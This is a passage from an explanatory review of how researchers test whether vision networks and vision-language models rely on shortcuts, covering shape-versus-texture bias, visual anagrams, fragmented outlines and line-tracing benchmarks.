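Even the 66% may overstate the networks' ability. The test has only 100 images, so if 317 networks answered by coin toss, the best would be expected to score about 64%. The human score, meanwhile, comes from only three people.

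Linsley and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced the networks' answers. The fine-tuned networks had learned to locate the camera and the ball, so overlooking these objects does not explain their failure. Linsley and colleagues go further and conclude that the networks do not estimate line of sight. That is likely, but the objects are also laid out differently in the new set, and a network that estimated line of sight imprecisely might do badly when both objects pass close to an obstacle. The results also do not show which features the networks used, as the researchers acknowledge.

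### How to choose alterations

It is best to first list the strategies that could explain the network's original score and work out what answer each would produce on a proposed altered image. If they would all produce the same answer, the network's response won't show which strategy it uses, however different the image looks from the original.

Tartaglini and colleagues ran this kind of test with their coloured shapes. In training, "different" objects had differed in shape, colour and texture, so comparing any one of the three was enough to tell "same" from "different". The eight test sets covered every combination of matching and differing shape, colour and texture. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each transformer classified as "same".

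| What the two objects share | Correct | Compares only colour | Trained from scratch | CLIP, coloured shapes | CLIP, plain grey shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Texture | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Texture and shape | 0 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 24 |
| Colour | 0 | 100 | 86 | 12 | 0 |
| Colour and shape | 0 | 100 | 87 | 41 | 47 |
| Colour and texture | 0 | 100 | 96 | 89 | 2 |
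| All three | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The transformer trained from scratch followed the colour rule closely. The CLIP transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes had a perfect score on its ordinary test, yet it called 89% of pairs "same" when they matched in colour and texture but differed in shape. After fine-tuning on plain grey shapes, it made this mistake only 2% of the time.

The same approach works for vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) showed such models samples and had them choose between two pictures. One picture showed three green circles, which matched the samples in the number of objects but not in colour or shape. The other showed five red squares, which matched the objects in one of the samples but not their number. In each family of open models tested, the larger model chose the picture with the matching number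 30 to 73 percentage points more often than the smaller one. Three leading models performed at ceiling when the relation was order, but not when it was number.

Each alteration should change only one factor. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ only in the property that determines the answer, and it varies the total area of the dots separately from their number, so a model cannot always rely on a larger area to mean more dots. Puebla and Bowers' lines set could be split in a similar way. One new set would keep the original outlines but build both shapes in each "different" pair from the same parts. Another would use bent lines but put unrelated shapes in each "different" pair. If the network failed only on the first set, the cause would be how it compares shapes, and if it failed only on the second, the cause would be the unfamiliar lines.

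The tests should also include a control, a change that shouldn't affect any of the strategies under consideration. If accuracy falls there too, the network may be sensitive to almost any change, and its failures on the other altered images are weak evidence of which strategy it uses. A second task on the same altered images can help show whether the network still detects the relevant objects. If it correctly classifies whether two redrawn shapes are side by side, but not whether they are identical, it has at least located the shapes.

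As with the closed outlines, researchers should re-fit the threshold for each set, unless they use a measure such as AUC that doesn't depend on one. Tartaglini and colleagues found that a badly placed threshold explained part, but not all, of failures such as the 50% accuracy on outlines after fine-tuning on coloured shapes.

Finally, researchers should test people on the same images. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability. The abstract of *The 3D-PC* describes people as nearly perfect on VPT-basic, although they got about one image in eight wrong. If people also fail on an altered set, the alterations may have changed more than the researchers intended.

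### What a pass or a failure can show

How much a result should change one's mind depends on how likely it was under each strategy:

$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{intended})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{shortcut})}$$

Suppose a network using the intended strategy would have a 60% chance of passing a test with new line colours, because unfamiliar colours might confuse it anyway, and one using a particular shortcut would have a 20% chance. A pass then triples the odds in favour of the intended strategy, and a failure halves them. If the shortcut had a 60% chance of passing as well, neither result would change the odds at all. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

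A pass is therefore evidence only against the shortcuts that would have failed the test. The test with 3D objects on a table ruled out pixel matching, because rotation and lighting change the pixels, but it did not rule out colour matching. There may also be shortcuts nobody has thought of, which the formula does not account for. Passing several tests that target different shortcuts is stronger evidence than passing many similar tests.

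A network that uses the intended strategy can also fail on altered images, for example if it traces whole outlines but only dark ones. A failure is much stronger evidence of a shortcut if it follows the pattern that the shortcut would produce. In the table of coloured shapes, the transformer trained from scratch lost accuracy in this way, with outputs of "same" when the colours matched and "different" when they didn't, whatever the shape and texture.

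### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes this problem with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it uses that knowledge. English speakers who accidentally say "swimmed" still know the past tense of "swim". Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they know something about gravity, but they still drop their toys because their motor control is poor.

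Firestone, a psychologist, recommends accounting for such limits before concluding that a machine and a person differ deeply. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by passing its images through a model of the retina, or give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of possible answers. They can also adapt the task to each, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers.

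This argument could excuse any failure, because someone could always say that the network understands sameness but the latest test was unfair. A competence that never shows on any fair version of the test explains nothing, because the network behaves exactly as it would without it. Firestone accepts that failures can count as evidence against a competence. A chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent it from speaking English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

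Firestone's example of a similar failure in machines was the same-different task. The networks had only two answers to choose from, the images were simple, and several animal species could do comparable tasks. The essay limits its conclusion to the networks tested and allows that another test might reveal the ability. In *Same or Different?*, a Quanta Magazine article, Puebla went further and called it very unlikely that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves, but Funke advised caution about claims that they cannot learn the concept.

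The caution was justified, since Gupta and colleagues later got networks of the same small designs to generalise to most of the redrawn sets. But they trained new networks, so their result doesn't show that the earlier ones had a hidden ability to do this. Altered-image tests directly address only what a trained network has learned, not what its architecture could learn.

Anyone who claims that a network has a hidden competence should be able to say what is hiding it, and removing that obstacle should improve the results. If the obstacle is that the drawings are unfamiliar, for example, training the network on them for some other purpose should help. Puebla and Bowers tested this by training networks on the same-different task with other images while also training them on a different task with the test drawings. Performance on the same-different task still dropped substantially on the drawings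 that the networks had seen only for the other task.

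## Checking whether object recognition uses overall shape

Researchers long assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects in photographs by their shape. They thought that early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise a car from how the parts fit together. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) gave some support to this account by showing that networks trained on photographs had become sensitive to small differences in shape and could account for many of the judgements people make about shapes. But a photograph of a car also shows tyres, headlights and tarmac, and a network might need only a few such details to name the car.

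### How much small patches reveal

BagNets classify an image by averaging the evidence from small patches, so they can be used to measure how well local details alone identify an object. Brendel and Bethge trained them on ImageNet, using photographs 224 pixels wide. The usual score is top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the true class is among the network's five best guesses out of 1,000. Random guessing would score 0.5%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the figures for 9-pixel patches and for an ordinary ResNet-50.

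| Network | Patch width | Share of the photograph in one patch | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | – | 92.9% |

Patches 17 pixels wide were enough to match AlexNet's accuracy. The patches that gave the most evidence for a class were often odd. Fingers in front of a greenish background counted towards "tench", a large fish that people tend to hold up for the camera. Writing counted towards "book jacket", so the model confused book jackets with T-shirts and websites.

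ImageNet is therefore not a global task, and a high score on it is not evidence that a network uses overall shape. A transformer's success with 90% of the patches hidden supports the same conclusion. Ordinary networks might still use shape, so Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that these networks behave like BagNets.

In one test, researchers turned photographs into textures, which kept the local features but scattered them across the image. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images much harder to recognize. However, the program makes each texture by matching statistics from a network's hidden layers, so it tends to preserve the features such a network responds to. This makes the result weaker evidence that VGG-16 relies on local features. The method also didn't work for ResNets, for reasons nobody fully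 understood.

Their other test avoids this problem. They blanked out patches of the image one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, as in a BagNet, the two were almost equal when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more, so a bag of local features describes ResNet-152 less well than it describes VGG-16, for which it is a good description.

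### Setting shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on shape or texture when the two disagree. In their earlier tests, networks did far worse than people at recognizing silhouettes and edge drawings, but the networks had not been trained on such images. They therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs. They used a style-transfer program to repaint a photograph of one object, such as a cat, with the texture of another, such as an elephant.

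The images covered 16 classes. The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 photographs of textures, and used only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. This gave 1,280 images, of which 80 had the same class for shape and texture and so contained no conflict. For the other 1,200, they counted the answers that matched the shape and those that matched the texture:

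$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The ten people in this experiment were given neutral instructions and told there was no right or wrong answer. Another ten were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

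Geirhos and colleagues attributed the networks' preference for texture to the training images. To test this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that milder changes to the training images, such as blurring, also raised shape bias, and did so more than changing the architecture did.

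The retrained ResNet-50 may not recognise objects by their overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the repainted images force a network to combine distant parts, because BagNet-9 scored only 10.0% on them. But BagNet-33 reached 48.9%, nearly a hundred times the score from guessing. Repainting changes an object's surface but keeps short stretches of its outline, such as the curve of an ear. A network could learn to rely on these and score as strongly shape-biased without using the arrangement of the parts.

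### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Shape bias measures a network's preference for shape over texture, so it can rise without the network getting better at recognising shapes. Suppose a network names the shape in 300 of the 1,200 images and the texture in 700, which gives a shape bias of 30%. Further training weakens its response to texture, and it now names the shape in the same 300 images, the texture in only 100, and neither in the other 800. Its shape bias has risen to 75%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

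Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network more places to find it. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background and tested 86 networks again. The scores rose substantially, even though the shapes were the same. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the one from training on repainted images.

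Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the same objection about the background and add two more. One is that the texture images also contain colours and small contours, which style transfer carries over. For some classes this is hard to avoid. A "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of one small bottle.

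Their remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have biased the human score towards shape. The experiment in which people tried to name the texture only partly answers this objection if they saw the same icons.

An earlier experiment shows how much the score depends on the images. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The texture covered only the object. VGG-19 gave the shape's class a higher probability than the texture's class for 17 of the 40 images. These were 14 of the 20 images of man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 images of animals.

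VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images and the texture for 4. The shape-bias formula ignores the other 31 images, where the first choice matched neither, so it would give VGG-19 a score of 56%, far above the 17.2% of the similar VGG-16 on cue-conflict images. A shape-bias score should therefore always be reported with the share of images it leaves out.

### Removing one cue at a time

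Burgert and colleagues propose weakening a single cue and measuring how much accuracy falls, which doesn't require two cues to compete. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 classes and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
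- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of class names instead of icons. The researchers tested 12 networks on the same images. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and five of the networks.

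| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy under smoothing and almost three quarters under the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The two rows for ResNet-50 strongly support part of this conclusion, since the same architecture did far better on the 6 × 6 shuffle after modern training. Training isn't the only factor, though, because EfficientNet remained as vulnerable as the basic ResNet-50.

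The comparison between texture and shape is less reliable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both should therefore lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also adds straight seams that photographs don't contain. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the filter leaves some texture and that the alterations can introduce artefacts.

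The 3 × 3 shuffle is the most relevant one for testing the use of overall shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, so it could usually recognise objects without the pieces in their original arrangement. But people kept 96.5%, and they can certainly recognise objects by overall shape. A piece 75 pixels wide may contain a whole face or wheel, which is enough to identify many objects. An observer who can recognise objects in shuffled photographs may therefore still use overall shape when the photographs are intact.

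The dispute over texture also matters less here than the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper might suggest, because local shape, such as the curve of an ear, is as much a local cue as fur is. If the networks rely on it, they are still not using the whole object. The balance between cues also varies with the type of image. The same architecture depended more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, and more on colour when trained on medical ones.

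### Rearranging the parts

To test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, researchers need images without the texture and colour that could let it recognise the object anyway. Baker and colleagues used outline drawings of 40 objects, all of which people named easily. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 ranked the correct class first for any of them. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also have thin dark lines on white. As with the closed outlines in new colours, the networks may have failed simply because the drawings were unfamiliar.

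Their last experiment is much harder to explain this way. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, the researchers took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and altered them in two ways.

The researchers first rearranged the parts of each object, which destroyed its overall shape but kept many of its local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same answers as before. The researchers then kept each object's overall shape and made small-scale changes to its contour. People had no difficulty recognizing the objects, but the networks could no longer classify them.

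Unfamiliar contours might explain why the networks failed on the second kind of image, but not why they succeeded on the first, because a silhouette with its parts in the wrong places is at least as unfamiliar as the original. The networks' answers matched those of a rule based on local edges, including where people would answer differently.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, made a subtler change. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. (York University, where Elder works, calls the altered animals "Frankensteins".) The flip made recognition harder for people but not for the networks. However, Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip has no effect on a symmetrical silhouette, and plain black shapes may hide some differences in arrangement.

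A network could also register an arrangement internally without using it to name objects. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, showed an ImageNet network three corners of a triangle without the edges between them. Its internal response was closer to its response to a complete triangle when the corners lined up than when they pointed in random directions. A network of the same design trained on random noise did not show this effect.

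They take this as a sign that training on photographs teaches a network to complete figures, as people do. But corners that line up also point the same way as the corners of a complete triangle, so a network that detected each corner separately might produce a similar result.

Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) extended these tests to three dimensions in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, using objects made only of points scattered over their surfaces. They varied the number of points, the local geometry and the arrangement of the parts. They had expected the networks to learn local geometry well but overall shape only to a limited extent. As their title indicates, they attribute human-like processing to hierarchical abstraction, in which a network summarises small groups of points and then combines those summaries into larger ones.

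### The same pieces, two different objects

A scrambled silhouette has no correct label. If a network still labels a scrambled bear "bear", its answer doesn't depend on how the pieces are arranged, but a changed label may only mean that scrambling disrupted the network's classification. Doshi and colleagues solved this problem with visual anagrams, pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

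The images come from a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. At every step, the program calculates what noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces of the picture and does the same for an elephant. It puts the second correction back into the original order, combines it with the first and applies the result. After many steps, the picture looks like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

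The set has 72 pairs covering nine animals. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both images correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random guessing gives a Configural Shape Score (CSS) of 1/81, or about 1.2%. A rule that uses only the pieces and ignores their order gives the same answer to both images, so it never gets both right and scores exactly zero. The score therefore measures ability, and suppressing texture can't raise it the way it can raise shape bias.

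| Network | ImageNet accuracy (first choice) | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The best networks scored almost as well as people. The two ViT-B/16 networks have similar designs and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet one solved 56 pairs and the other 17. Part of this gap might come from how the researchers obtained the answers, since they compared SigLIP's output with written class names and used an ordinary classifier for the other network. But a gap this large is still good evidence that training affects whether a network uses arrangement.

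Across all 86 networks, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted images, or on images with small changes designed to fool the network, raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images highlighted small fragments rather than whole objects. This fits the suspicion that a network can become shape-biased by following local edges.

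A model might still solve the task from the junctions between pieces, because each arrangement creates different ones. Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, which solved two, one and four of the 72 pairs, while guessing would solve about one. Small areas around the junctions are therefore of little use, but the pieces are 64 pixels wide, so no patch could cover much of two neighbouring pieces. A network with somewhat wider patches might recognise a wolf from an eye and an ear in adjacent pieces, without using the rest of the body. Testing BagNets with wider patches could show how much of the arrangement the task requires.

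To see how the successful networks do it, the researchers restricted attention in DINOv2, a transformer that divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. The anagram score dropped sharply when patches in a middle layer could draw only on neighbours within one or two steps, but hardly changed when they could draw only on patches further away. The ViT-B/16 trained on class labels, which scored much lower, depended less on distant patches.

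This is strong evidence that DINOv2 needs long-range information in its middle layers. Doshi and colleagues also call this information sufficient, but that is less certain because they restricted attention only in the targeted layers, and patches could still exchange information with their neighbours in the other layers.

The internal responses of EVA-CLIP, a second high-scoring network, followed a similar pattern. In its early layers, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar responses than two wolves made from different pieces. The later layers reversed this, and by the end, sharing pieces had no effect on how similar the responses to two images were. In every layer of ResNet-50, which had an anagram score of 16.7%, images made from the same pieces produced the most similar responses.

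### Objects reduced to fragments

The anagrams keep every surface detail and change only the arrangement, whereas Lonnqvist and colleagues did almost the opposite with fragmented outlines. They varied the number of fragments in nine steps, from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fit along the contours without overlapping. Each of the 50 people saw 48 objects from 12 classes at every step, followed by complete contours and colour photographs.

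The researchers tested 621 networks without further training by translating their ImageNet answers into the 12 classes. For a larger group of 1,038 networks, they trained a linear readout on 120 fragmented images at each level. The table gives approximate average accuracies, calculated from the curves they fitted to the results for people and pretrained networks. Chance accuracy is 8.33%.

| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a fitted readout | Networks without fitting |
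|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

People could name about half the objects from 35% of the fragments. Networks with a fitted readout did as well as people on the sparsest images, perhaps because they had been trained on similar ones. But doubling the number of fragments raised people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with only about 6 points for these networks and 3 points for networks without a fitted readout.

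GPT-4o came close to human accuracy when given only the instructions that people had received. A neural network can therefore recognise fragmented objects, but the score doesn't show which part of the model's design or training made the difference.

Among networks with a fitted readout, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training images (0.814), which corresponds to about two thirds of the variation in accuracy. Its correlation with computation per image was only 0.334. The first correlation may overstate the effect of more data on a typical network. The researchers trained about half of the networks themselves, some on only about 500 images, and such a wide range tends to raise a correlation. Networks with more training images also often differ in other ways, such as learning from captions.

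The kind of training images may matter as well as their number. *Computational origins of shape perception* describes models that learned from the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks. By removing different kinds of experience from the training, the researchers found that the models needed varied views linked in time, such as those an animal gets as it moves around an object. Collections of separate photographs don't provide such views.

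Lonnqvist and colleagues also measured integration bias, their term for accuracy with short line segments minus accuracy with plain dots. Networks with a larger integration bias recognised more objects overall, which they attribute to contour integration. The correlation alone is weak support for this explanation. A network that guesses on both kinds of image has an integration bias of about zero, so some correlation is almost inevitable.

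They therefore also trained several small ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs together with fragmented versions of the same photographs. The networks developed an integration bias and got better at recognising fragmented objects, but became slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. Their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose above that of the ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, even though none had trained on images in which shape and texture conflicted.

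The fragmented images contain no texture or colour, so the networks might have learned to rely less on both. To test this, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained other networks on complete contours, which also lack texture and colour. This had little or no effect on shape bias, so the gain from fragmented images probably came from the gaps. Training on dots alone was also enough to beat the network trained on repainted images, so the gain didn't depend on fragments that point along the outline.

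Whether these networks learned to use overall shape is less clear. A few fragments may be enough to show a cup's handle, and the researchers did not report how well a BagNet could do on such images. The rise in shape bias doesn't prove it either, since training on repainted images also raised shape bias without helping much on the anagrams. Testing the fragment-trained networks on the anagrams would be a more direct check.

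## Checking whether vision-language models follow a line

Many of the checks so far involve retraining the network, fitting a readout or restricting its attention. The companies behind the leading vision-language models rarely allow the access this requires, but researchers can still control which cues an image contains. If a model's accuracy falls when they remove a cue that the intended strategy doesn't need, the model was probably using that cue.

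### What colour matching can earn

Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested models this way with a task called Circuit Connections. Each image shows a board with numbered ports, 4 to 10 labelled components around it, and wires from the ports to the components. The model has to name the component wired to a given port. In the easiest version, every wire has its own colour, so matching the colours at the ends of the wires is enough. In the standard version, each wire has one of five colours, chosen at random. In the hardest version, all the wires in an image are the same colour.

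A model can do well on the standard version without following a wire. It can note the colour at the port and pick at random among the components with a wire of that colour. If $k$ wires share a colour, this rule gets one of the $k$ right on average. The expected number of right answers in an image is therefore the number of different colours in it. With $n$ components, one wire each and $c$ equally likely colours, the accuracy is

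$$\frac{c\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^{n}\right]}{n}$$

An image with seven components and five possible colours contains 3.95 different colours on average, so colour matching is right 3.95/7, or about 56%, of the time. Guessing is right 14% of the time. Averaged over images with 4 to 10 components, colour matching is right about 58% of the time and guessing about 16%.

These figures are based on one wire per component, a number Berman and Deng do not specify. If each of seven components had two wires, more components would share the port's colour and the rule would score only about 38%. That is still far above the 14% expected from guessing, so a standard score well above 14% is not evidence that a model follows wires.

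When all the wires have the same colour, colour matching is no better than guessing. The best model on this version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 27% of 125 images. This is too far above chance to be luck, but far below the 99.5% a person scored on the standard version.

Nearly every model did better when each wire had its own colour, so the low scores did not come only from misreading the labels or the question. But colour also helps someone who follows the wire, because it shows which line continues after a crossing. The drop in scores without distinct colours therefore doesn't prove that the models were matching colours. A sharper test would make colour misleading. For example, each wire could change colour halfway, so that its far end matched a different port, and the prompt could explain that wires may do this. Colour matching would then lead to a predictable wrong answer.

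### Distance and crossings

Berman and Deng also looked at which wires the models got wrong. They estimated how the odds of a right answer changed with the straight-line distance from port to component and with the number of other wires crossing the one in question. The table shows their estimates for the three best models, converted into multipliers, so a value of 0.5 means the odds halve.

| Model | Each crossing, one colour | Each crossing, unique colours | Each 100 pixels, one colour | Each 100 pixels, unique colours |
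|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| o4-mini | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

We can infer little about strategy from the effect of distance. A model that follows wires has more chances to make a mistake on a longer one, but a model that guessed a nearby component would also do worse on distant ones. Crossings are better evidence, because they should have little effect on a guess based on closeness. All three models did significantly worse with more crossings when the wires shared a colour, but not when each wire had its own. We would expect this from a model that follows wires and sometimes takes the wrong one at a crossing. However, longer wires also tend to cross more wires, and even the best model gave only about 34 right answers on the single-colour version, so the effects of distance and crossings are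 hard to separate.

Berman and Deng conclude that most of the models cannot trace lines. They call the evidence on three others inconclusive, because those models could be tracing badly or using better heuristics. In their conference slides, they state more firmly that models cannot trace lines without colour cues or other heuristics, but the paper's more cautious conclusion fits the data better. The later conference abstract of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* adds GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to the models that failed its tests.

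### Listing every dot along the way

The name of a component doesn't show how a model reached that answer, so Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, also asked for the route. They redrew Circuit Connections with wires of a single colour that never cross or overlap, and placed coloured dots along each wire. The model had to list the dots in order and then name the component, and an answer counted only if all of it was right. The test used 354 wires in 50 images.

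Their other test, Swirl, uses a single spiral with eight dots, each a different colour. The line stays the same length, but the number of turns rises from about 1.6 to about 2.5, so neighbouring turns get closer together. Ten people also did this test, with 20 seconds per image. The circuit scores for the last three models in the table are calculated from Hong and colleagues' error counts.

| Observer | Circuits | Spiral, loose | Spiral, medium | Spiral, tight |
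|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 100% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.5% | 43.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.5% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4% | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.6% | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% |

Doubling the resolution of the tight spirals made little difference. GPT-5.4's score rose from 20.3% to 22.0%, and the largest gain was 7.3 percentage points, for Kimi K3.

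Scoring whole sequences is strict, since a model that found the next dot 92% of the time would complete only about half of the spirals. But the models' mistakes were not spread evenly along the line. On the circuits, 40–54% of each model's errors were jumps, in which the model started on the right wire, then switched to a nearby one and followed it. Many other errors came at the first dot, which GPT-5.4 got wrong on about 14% of wires and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 36%.

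On the tighter spirals, most models typically jumped straight outward to the dot on the next turn. The medium spirals have about four dots per turn, and accuracy dropped after the fourth dot. Qwen3-VL-235B got the first four dots right in 67.3% of images but the first five in only 15.3%. GPT-5.4 fell from 85.7% to 69.7% at the same point, then barely fell further over the last three dots.

A model could slip outward at any of the first four dots, since the next turn runs beside all of them. The sharp drop after the fourth dot suggests that some models treated the dots as two rings, going around the inner ring and then moving to the outer one. A model could do this using only the positions of the dots, without following the line.

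Swirl also allows a shortcut that always gives the right answer. On a regular spiral, every dot is further from the centre than the one before, so a model can sort the dots by distance from the centre. Kimi K3's written reasoning on a tight spiral shows an attempt to do this, with an estimated radius for each dot. A high score on spirals is therefore weaker evidence of line following than a high score on the circuits. The shortcut would fail if the line sometimes turned back towards the centre.

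### Keeping the dot, losing the next one

Hong and colleagues could study the internals of two smaller models because the developers had released the weights. In the simplest image, the model had to list four dots on one straight line. The researchers then added a parallel line on one side, and then another on the other side. As a control, they kept all the dots from the two added lines but removed the lines.

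They also trained linear readouts, called probes, on the models' internal activity. One probe was trained to predict a dot's colour from the activity for the patches around it. Another was trained to predict the colour of the next dot along the line from the same activity, where guessing would be right one time in seven (14%). These are the results for probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it.

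| Added beside the line | Tracing accuracy | Probe for current dot | Probe for next dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One parallel line | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Dots without lines | 99% | 100% | 46.6% |
| Two parallel lines | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

The other model, InternVL3.5-8B, showed the same general pattern. Its tracing accuracy fell from 99% to 87% and then 33%. Hong and colleagues conclude that nearby lines weaken the information about where a line continues, and that this happens before the language model becomes involved.

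The control shows that clutter alone doesn't cause the failures, but also that the probe for the next dot poorly predicts whether the model will succeed. With loose dots beside the line, this probe did slightly worse than with one parallel line, yet tracing was almost perfect. Even with nothing beside the line, the probe was right only 57% of the time, while the model made no mistakes. The model must be using information that this linear probe misses, or combining information from several places. Half of the accuracy lost with two parallel lines was already lost at the first dot, so many of these failures came from not finding the right line rather than from drifting off it.

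Another experiment varied how closely the neighbouring lines resembled the right one. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.7% when they ran parallel to it and shared part of its colour sequence, and 99.7% when they did neither. The researchers then measured how much attention the second dot's patches paid to the correct third dot, compared with dots on the two neighbouring lines:

$$\Delta = a_{\text{next}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_{\text{neighbour 1}} + a_{\text{neighbour 2}}\right)$$

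A positive $\Delta$ means that the model attends more to the correct line. In the early and middle layers of the vision encoder, $\Delta$ was lowest for the most similar lines and highest for the least similar ones, which is consistent with the model's accuracy.

### More parameters, reasoning and instructions

Making the model larger helped only a little. Hong and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters on the spirals, and even the largest did badly on the tight ones. Larger vision encoders also did not make the next dot much easier to decode with a probe.

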